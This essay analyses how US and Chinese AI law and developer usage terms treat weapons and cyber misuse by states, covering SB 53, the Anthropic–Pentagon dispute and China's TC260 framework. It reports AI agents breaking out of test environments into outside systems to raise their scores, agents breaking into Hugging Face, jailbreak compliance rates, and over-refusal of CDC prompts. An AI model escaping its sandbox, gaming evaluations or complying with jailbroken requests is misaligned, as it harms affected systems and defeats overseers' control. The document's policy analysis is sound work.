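In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

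These findings are useful evidence about misuse, but not about how the Chinese state uses AI. CAISI was mainly worried that Americans might adopt insecure Chinese models. A model that complies with nearly every malicious request is at least as dangerous to China, where criminals can also download it.

On 12 June 2026, a week after the June memorandum, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The article calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Previous controls had focused on chips and the tools for making them.

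The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. The company calls the order a misunderstanding and says it is working to restore access, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026).

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that this did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

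The order does not prove that Washington regards foreign states as attackers. It applied equally to a Chinese intelligence officer and a Canadian nurse, while an American criminal who knew the same jailbreak could have carried on if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones. The choice of export controls suggests a concern with foreign rivals, but it could also just mean that they were the quickest power available.

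The US government was also a customer for these capabilities. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic planned to offer it first through Project Glasswing, a programme of about 200 organisations that includes the government. NDTV Profit notes that the models are strategically valuable because they can find vulnerabilities. That ability therefore gave American agencies a reason to want access as well as a reason to deny it to foreigners.

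### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

California passed SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The law, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers". These are people or companies that train a general model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

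Nearly everything in the act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of behaviour by the model:

- giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon
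- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition then excludes three sources of risk: "lawful activity of the federal government", information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The federal exception was not in the original bill, and a California State Assembly analysis lists it among the exemptions that legislators added by amendment.

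The weapons part of California's definition applies regardless of who receives the help. The test is whether the model's assistance is at an expert's level, so help for a state laboratory full of experts can qualify, whereas Executive Order 14110 focused on "non-experts". The definition also has no requirement about where the victims are, so more than 50 deaths abroad would seem to be enough. The EU's definition requires an impact on the EU market.

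The cyber part is much narrower, covering only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If hackers use a model to write malware and plan intrusions but a person makes the important decisions, the attack falls outside this part of the definition, even if it shuts down a power grid. This excludes much of what a state hacking unit would plausibly do, because such units have skilled staff and good reasons to control their operations. But the exclusion applies equally to criminal gangs and has nothing to do with sovereignty.

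### A federal agency under SB 53

Suppose the Pentagon uses a frontier model to plan an attack on an enemy's air defences, and the operation kills more than 50 people. If the operation is lawful, the developer's assessment doesn't have to include any risk from it, however many people might die.

The act doesn't specify whose law determines what is "lawful", but a Californian court would presumably look to US law. An authorised intrusion into a foreign network can be lawful in the United States and a crime in the country where the computers are. A secret programme to make biological weapons would be illegal under US law too, so the exception would not cover it. However, the developer might have trouble telling such a programme from vaccine research, and the act sets no standard for how sure the developer must be.

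An agency could also train a frontier model itself, which the June 2026 memorandum allows when commercial products are unsuitable. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person", and American courts usually presume that this word excludes the government unless the legislature clearly includes it. Even if SB 53 did cover federal agencies, California would have little power to enforce it against them, because the Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 that states cannot control the lawful operations of the federal government.

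The exception therefore matters less for the agency, which California could hardly regulate, than for the private company that supplies it. It also limits protection for the company's employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess safety risks when they report that their employer's activities pose a serious danger, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk, a term subject to the same federal exception. An engineer who thinks a lawful military project is recklessly dangerous can't rely on this protection and would need another ground, such as evidence that the company had broken the act or some other law.

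The exception covers only the federal government, not California's own agencies or allied governments. If the British defence ministry uses a Californian company's model, the risks from its work count the same as those from any other customer's.

### Contractors

SB 53 generally still applies to a frontier developer that sells to the Pentagon. Making a new model available to an agency counts as deployment, so the company would normally have to publish a report on the model that includes summaries of its risk assessments. The company may redact the report to protect national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as secrecy permits, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

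A frontier developer's contract with a federal body can override its duties under SB 53, because the law does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with such a contract. If the contract forbids the company to disclose that a classified version of a model exists, the company does not have to publish a report on that version. In effect, a federal agency and its supplier can write their own exemption from parts of a state safety law, but only where the contract and the law actually conflict. A contract that doesn't address disclosure would not excuse the company from reporting.

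The clause also seems not to cover models that reach the military through other firms, such as defence contractors that build them into larger systems. A contract between the Pentagon and one of those firms is not a contract with a frontier developer, unless the firm trains frontier models itself. State law could then require the developer to publish information that its contract with the firm requires it to keep secret. The act also gives way to federal law that preempts it, so the developer would have to argue that federal secrecy law does so.

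A contractor that only uses a frontier model has no reporting duties under SB 53. Whether the risks from its work count depends on whether the work is "activity of the federal government", a phrase the act doesn't define. Running an operation on a military commander's orders probably qualifies, but developing a hacking tool in the hope of selling it to an agency probably doesn't, because there is no federal activity yet.

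### Foreign governments

The weapons part of the definition clearly covers a foreign government's request to a Californian company's model for help with a nerve agent. It has no exception for foreign governments, so a large developer that can foresee such a request should include it in its risk assessment. But SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and does not require it to consider any particular attacker, so a developer could publish a plan that covers terrorists and never mentions states.

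The rules on theft are similarly general. The developer's plan must describe how it protects unreleased model files from "internal or external parties", which is broad enough to include foreign spies. The act doesn't specify how strong an attacker the company must stop, unlike the EU code, which specifies ten hackers with a €1 million budget. The theft of a model is a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied the files and used them quietly for espionage would not trigger that part of the reporting rule.

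SB 53 can require American companies to consider hostile states, but it can't regulate those states. If a foreign government trained a frontier model through a state-owned company that offered it in California, the company would count as a person under SB 53, like any other company. If the government's own military laboratory trained the model for its own use, the lab might not count as a person, and a Californian court would have little power over it anyway.

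### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's June version used a somewhat different definition from California's, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators then agreed with Hochul to bring the act closer to California's law, so the analysis of CBRN weapons and autonomous cyberattacks is likely to be similar in both states.

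New York's act differs more clearly from California's law in enforcement. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Faster reporting would help if a foreign state used a model in an attack, but it doesn't change which attackers a company has to prepare for.

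The constitutional limits on California also apply to New York and to Illinois, whose SB 315 also deals with frontier AI. No state can regulate how the Pentagon uses a model, even if its legislators don't write an exception. States have more freedom to regulate the companies that supply the Pentagon. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a state may not discriminate against federal contractors, but contractors generally must obey state laws that treat everyone alike. A state could therefore require a developer to assess the risks of military use along with all the others, provided that this didn't obstruct federal operations or conflict with federal law. California instead chose to exclude lawful federal activity.

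## Military customers and the usage terms of US developers

Few public rules govern what the Pentagon may do with an AI model, so much depends on its contract with the developer. A developer can grant a customer an exception to its usage terms without approval from legislators or regulators, and the public may never see the exception.

A contract is a fairly fragile misuse provision because the customer can refuse to sign, buy from a competitor or press the developer to change the wording. Once the model is running on a classified network, the developer may also be unable to tell whether the customer is complying.

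### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain governments if it thinks the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. It made its first exceptions in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, these exceptions let selected agencies use the company's Claude models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity.

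Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, still gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of an exception. According to the page, all other restrictions remain, including the bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. The exceptions cover only models at AI Safety Level 2, one tier below the level at which Anthropic adds stronger protections against CBRN misuse. Anthropic has put its most capable models in the higher tier since May 2025, so on this wording a government could not get an exception for them.

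Anthropic decides whether a government body qualifies by considering whether the model suits the task, what the law allows the agency to do, and what safeguards the agency has against misuse and mistakes. It also considers how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. An allied country's agency could meet these criteria, but a dictatorship's intelligence service would presumably fail the one on oversight.

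The Pentagon's terms were looser than the help page suggests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy that applied to the Pentagon in January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. This permission was probably recent, because in October 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let defence customers conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. At that point, those customers used Claude only for tasks like analysing cyber threats.

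The help page and the Pentagon's terms do not strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic may not regard an authorised military operation as "malicious". But anyone relying on the page would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic did not allow any government to use Claude for hacking, when it did allow the Pentagon to. The published terms still banned malicious cyber operations, but this did not stop the company's most powerful customer from attacking foreign networks. The published ban on weapons design also remained in March. Anthropic may have changed the details since then. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports a revised policy from 12 November 2026 with new provisions on weapons development.

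Anthropic also has little ability to enforce the terms of its contract with the Pentagon. In the commercial version of Claude, the company can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, a monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. It therefore has to trust the Pentagon to follow the contract.

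### OpenAI's and Meta's terms

OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its public policy in January 2024, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It announced a deal for classified work with the Pentagon in late February 2026, just as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down. OpenAI says that the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance, and that the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

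OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on what existing rules already require, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that applied regardless of those rules. OpenAI said it would rely more on technical controls. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

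OpenAI's approach to weapons misuse could be stricter or looser than Anthropic's, depending on how OpenAI sets those safety systems. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will also refuse military users, whatever their contract allows, but OpenAI can loosen the refusals without changing the contract.

The terms for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, ban military, nuclear and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and soon extended it to some close allies. This is purely a customer exception, because it changes who the ban applies to but not which uses are banned. Meta cannot stop a foreign army that has downloaded the models from ignoring the terms.

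### What the Pentagon demanded

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon-wide AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

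Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, soon made this a general policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The technology site Notebookcheck quotes a passage requiring models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. On surveillance, he argued that AI can use large amounts of personal information in ways that existing law was not written to address. A use could therefore be lawful simply because legislators had not yet considered it.

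On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei in Washington and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might sabotage government systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

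Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

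Agencies acted quickly. The State Department cancelled its Anthropic work, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause projects that used it. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

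### The arguments

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over operations, and he thought that power should belong to the president and the officials who answer to him. This argument is serious even for someone who dislikes this administration's policies, because company executives are not elected, and if one supplier can ban autonomous weapons, another could ban aid to an unpopular ally.

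The Pentagon also argued that it could not rely on Claude. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a milder version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says Anthropic was free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the military.

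Anthropic denied having such control in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington. It argued that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the government tests every model before deployment. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for more than a year and had given the company a Top Secret clearance during that time. Amodei said he knew of no case in which Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed an operation.

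Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition, but it objected to being punished under the supply chain law. Congress had written that law with companies like Kaspersky and Huawei in mind, and the lawyers thought a disagreement over contract terms was nothing like covert sabotage for a hostile state.

Anthropic's position on control seems much stronger than the Pentagon's, since the government later dropped its claim that the company could access a deployed model. But that does not settle who should decide which uses are acceptable. Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had much less to argue about if Congress had written clear rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

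### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and Anthropic did not fit that description. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The judge noted that the Pentagon was still free to choose its suppliers.

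The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result by two votes to one on 25 September under the other statute, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority decided that the statute did not require hostile intent and that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations. The majority also thought the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public advocacy.

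Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority's evidence included one instance of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and Anthropic's alleged objection to a potential military operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute as well.

This evidence looks thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to the use in the military operation. The worry that a model might refuse an order in combat is reasonable, but it applies to any model trained to refuse anything.

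Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

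At the start of December 2026, therefore, one designation of Anthropic was permanently blocked and the other was in force. The Pentagon can still make its contractors remove Claude from military work, though according to Mondaq they don't have to until a contracting officer tells them in writing.

The ruling could affect other companies' misuse provisions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Developers would have to consider that risk if they wanted to keep their models out of a lawful weapons programme, or if their safeguards refused too many of a military user's questions.

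### Neither CBRN weapons nor offensive hacking was in dispute

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which Amodei described as the company's "only concerns" in a March 2026 statement. The dispute was not about CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

| Use | Anthropic's public terms, March 2026 | Its terms for the Pentagon, January 2026 | Did Anthropic refuse it in the 2026 talks? |
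|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Possible for selected agencies | Permitted | No |
| Offensive cyber operations | "Malicious" operations banned | Permitted | No |
| Designing weapons | Banned | Not among the permitted uses the court lists | Not one of the two refusals |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Use of weapons banned | Banned | Yes |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Domestic surveillance banned | Banned | Yes |

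Anthropic had already agreed to what the Pentagon wanted on cyber operations. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei included them, along with intelligence analysis and operational planning, in the work the company was proud to support.

A clause allowing "all lawful uses" would not have covered biological or chemical weapons, which treaties ban, but it could have covered the US government's lawful work on nuclear warheads. The two sides were not arguing about CBRN weapons, however.

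Michael has since described the dispute more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "weapons development" and battlefield management, but he did not mention CBRN weapons. He may have meant the public terms, which do ban weapons design. His complaint seems to conflict with the California court's finding that Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two kinds of restriction.

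The case is therefore good evidence that a government will fight limits a supplier places on the government's own forces. We can infer little from it about what would happen if a developer refused to help with a nuclear warhead or an attack on a power grid, because Anthropic did not test the Pentagon on nuclear warheads and had already permitted offensive cyber operations.

### Cyber capabilities for approved users

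Developers also make exceptions when they release models that are very good at finding software flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before releasing the model outside the company, and later extended access to government partners.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying Mythos that spring, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities.

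OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it planned to use Daybreak to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic has also expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which ConductAtlas says is for dual-use research, meaning work that could help defenders or attackers.

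These programmes exist because a developer often can't tell an attacker from a defender by reading a request. Someone who wants to repair a flaw in a hospital's software has to find it first, and may need to write working attack code to prove it is dangerous. An attacker would ask for the same things. Refusing all such requests would leave hospitals with flaws that someone else may find, but answering them all would help criminals.

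The developer can get around this by blocking the whole category of requests for the public, checking who an applicant is, and lifting the block for those it approves. Little else has to change. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. The rule against helping anyone break into a network then applies only to people the developer has not approved.

This is probably a sensible way to give defenders a head start. But much of the protection depends on the approval decision, and governments that attack other countries' networks can also have good reasons to be approved. The NSA, for example, protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. When US agencies find a flaw, they use an internal process to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for their own use. A developer that gives an agency access for defensive work may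 never learn what the agency decided.

To use the model, a foreign intelligence service would have to deceive the developer, steal an approved user's password or steal the model itself. These programmes are therefore a safeguard against foreign states, and a stronger one than a rule written only with amateurs in mind. They do much less to restrain the home government, which may be among the first to get access.

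In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The court's account does not specify the prompts, but the agency's scientists work with dangerous pathogens, and a safeguard against bioweapons could easily flag their work as a threat. Anthropic worked with the government to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its "mission and expertise". The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly as evidence against the company.

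## China's safety framework and its focus on terrorists and criminals

Most of China's public guidance on AI and weapons misuse is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had three versions since 2024. The first two versions describe the people who might use AI to build a weapon as amateurs, extremists and terrorists. Other states appear in the framework mainly as rivals that withhold technology from China.

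The standards committee TC260 publishes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The framework is not law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the second version to NIST's voluntary guidance in the United States, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary technical standards within four months of the first version, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content are already in force.

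The first version of the framework applies primarily to the private sector rather than to government, according to AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. The third version also gives the state a supervisory role. Government bodies improve the rules and monitor risks, while companies build safety into every stage of a product, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) from 央广网, the state broadcaster's website. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) does warn that government staff might leak secrets by typing them into an AI service, but this warning concerns carelessness rather than misuse.

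### Weapons in the first two versions

The weapons clause in version 1.0 is about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skills that "non-experts" need to design, synthesize, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The clause also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets.

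Much of this closely resembles Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed less than a year earlier. His order also referred to non-experts who might "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, and to automated attacks on "a wide range of potential targets". Neither document's wording fits a state weapons programme. Both governments were willing to describe the danger in the same terms, but TC260's drafters had very probably read the order, and if they borrowed from it, the overlap is weaker evidence that the two governments reached the same view separately.

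The lists of weapons differ slightly in that TC260 includes missiles and leaves out radiological weapons, probably because China's export controls also group nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology together. This is an odd list for a clause about amateurs, because a dirty bomb is arguably the easiest of these weapons for a terrorist group to make, while missiles mostly come from armies and their suppliers.

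TC260 recommends several countermeasures in version 1.0:

- keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training
- trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction
- limit each service to what the user actually needs, and remove features that people might abuse
- follow export controls when supplying models abroad

Keeping weapons data, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, out of training makes a model less useful to both a cult and an army. But a state laboratory can train the model further on its own data, while most terrorist cells have nothing comparable, so the measure protects mainly against amateurs.

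Tracing end use could detect misuse by a state as well as by a gang, but only while the developer can see what users are doing. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded such a model, the developer can trace little of what they do with it.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the new version kept the first version's structure and added detail, including a system for grading risks. It was also more specific about attackers, warning in a passage that Sheehan and Singer quote that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

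This changed the threat model from people who lack skill to people with certain allegiances. The wording of version 2.0 covers a trained virologist who works for a terrorist group, which the wording of version 1.0 did not. Neither version covers a virologist who works for a state weapons programme.

In Version 2.0, TC260 also worried that the knowledge might leak through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer think this section may be the Chinese government's most detailed admission that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. Yet one of the proposed remedies was again to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. This is only a partial remedy, because a model can still look up what it never learned.

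In the 2024 version of its framework, TC260 was concerned that AI could teach criminal techniques and help people hide crimes related to terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs. In the 2025 version, it added that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its answer, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying, was to strengthen the assessment of security flaws that spread from open models.

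### What changed in version 3.0

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's site. The biggest change is that the framework now deals at length with AI that acts in the world. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate sections on robots and on agents, which plan and carry out tasks, and an appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the appendix to personnel management because each agent gets an identity and limited powers, needs a person's approval for dangerous actions, and loses its credentials when it is retired.

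The framework also has high-level political backing. Its preface repeats, almost word for word, a line about AI innovation from Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, as reported in am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」*. One of its principles repeats his call to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Even though the framework isn't binding, companies would be unwise to ignore guidance that quotes the president.

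The framework now has a separate section on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that an attacker can carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. It uses the word "attackers" (攻击者), which covers a foreign intelligence service as well as a gang. But the section still emphasizes that AI lowers the barriers to attack, and therefore focuses on amateurs.

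The section's next point, on defence, comes closer to mentioning states. TC260 says that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail, and that uneven AI development will upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. It does not say whose balance, but the concern seems to extend beyond criminals, since countries with weaker AI would have weaker defences against countries with stronger AI.

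The last risk in the section is an agent that is given a legitimate task but breaks the rules, forms its own plan to attack and carries it out. Elsewhere in version 3.0, TC260 cites reports of models that broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It names no company, though OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face two months earlier. Because nobody asked for the attacks, these are failures of control rather than misuse.

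Threat models can differ from one harm to another, so none of this shows who the attackers are when the weapon is biological or nuclear.

In Version 3.0, TC260 says that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. This applies to a foreign army that downloads a Chinese model just as it does to a terrorist. TC260 also criticizes closed models, because outsiders have trouble checking their safeguards.

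China's next binding AI rules may cover agents rather than weapons. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told the newspaper that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

### Other states as a danger

The framework's clearest references to foreign states are about trade. In version 1.0, TC260 says that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain, leaving others without chips, software and tools. In version 3.0, it says that a few countries actually do this, and it adds services to the list. It doesn't name the United States, but nearly all readers will assume that is the country it means.

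OhmyNews considers this clause the most notable in the third version because it treats American export controls as an AI safety risk. An appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Washington would call those export controls a safeguard. Both governments can therefore say they want safe AI while each regards the other's policy as part of the problem.

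Another passage in version 1.0 also seems to refer to states. TC260 warns under "cognitive warfare" that AI-made propaganda can interfere in "internal affairs of other countries" and threaten their sovereignty. A private group could do this, but it is usually governments that accuse each other of it. However, the passage covers propaganda, not weapons or hacking.

Chinese officials outside TC260 are much more direct. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on six AI risks, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises. He warned that "hostile forces" were using deepfakes and automated accounts against China's political system. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making it faster to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, and he saw serious danger to China's critical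 infrastructure. The last risk he listed was military, and he cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as proof that AI was becoming a key part of war.

Beijing's fears extend beyond the terrorists described in the framework. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so his job includes worrying about foreign states. TC260 writes guidance for companies, which can act on a suspicious customer but can do very little about a war in the Middle East. Even so, a Chinese company that based its threat model only on the weapons passages in the framework's first two versions would have no particular reason to plan for misuse by a state.

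### The 2023 initiative

The focus on terrorists and criminals goes back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government announced in October 2023. TC260 says it wrote version 1.0 of the framework to implement this initiative. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes the initiative's main passage on misuse, which calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime groups.

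The initiative calls on countries to "prevent and fight" terrorists' use of AI, but its next sentence asks only that all countries, and major ones in particular, take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using AI in the military field. The initiative therefore mentions armed forces but does not count anything they do as misuse.

### How Chinese law separates the military

China has no single AI act, and the closest thing to one is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, a binding regulation from 2023. Article 2 applies the measures to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

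The Chinese measures apply only to services offered to the public, which excludes the People's Liberation Army (PLA) without mentioning it. They do not apply to a model that a military laboratory trains for its own use. The same is true of a chatbot that a bank builds for its staff, so the exclusion has little to do with sovereignty. If a Chinese company offers one version of a model to the public and adapts another for the PLA, the measures cover only the public version. They leave very little room for argument about the PLA's version, unlike the EU AI Act.

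Three broader laws mention the military but leave the rules for it to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and which Xi chairs. Article 54 of the Data Security Law of 2021 has the Commission write its own rules for protecting military data "in accordance with" the law. Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law, as passed in 2016, leaves the security of military networks to the Commission but doesn't require its rules to follow the rest of the law. The Biosecurity Law of 2020 has a similar clause on the armed forces' biosecurity work. The clause doesn't permit them to build biological weapons, which the same law bans.

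Unlike the exemptions in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, these clauses name a body to make the rules. The Commission could in principle be stricter than the civilian regulator, but it publishes few of its rules, so outsiders can't tell whether it is. The result is similar to the classified annex that the White House ordered in June 2026.

The clauses also cover only the military, so they do not apply to Chen's Ministry of State Security, which is not part of the armed forces. The ministry hardly needs them, though, because a hacking tool it builds for itself is not a public service either.

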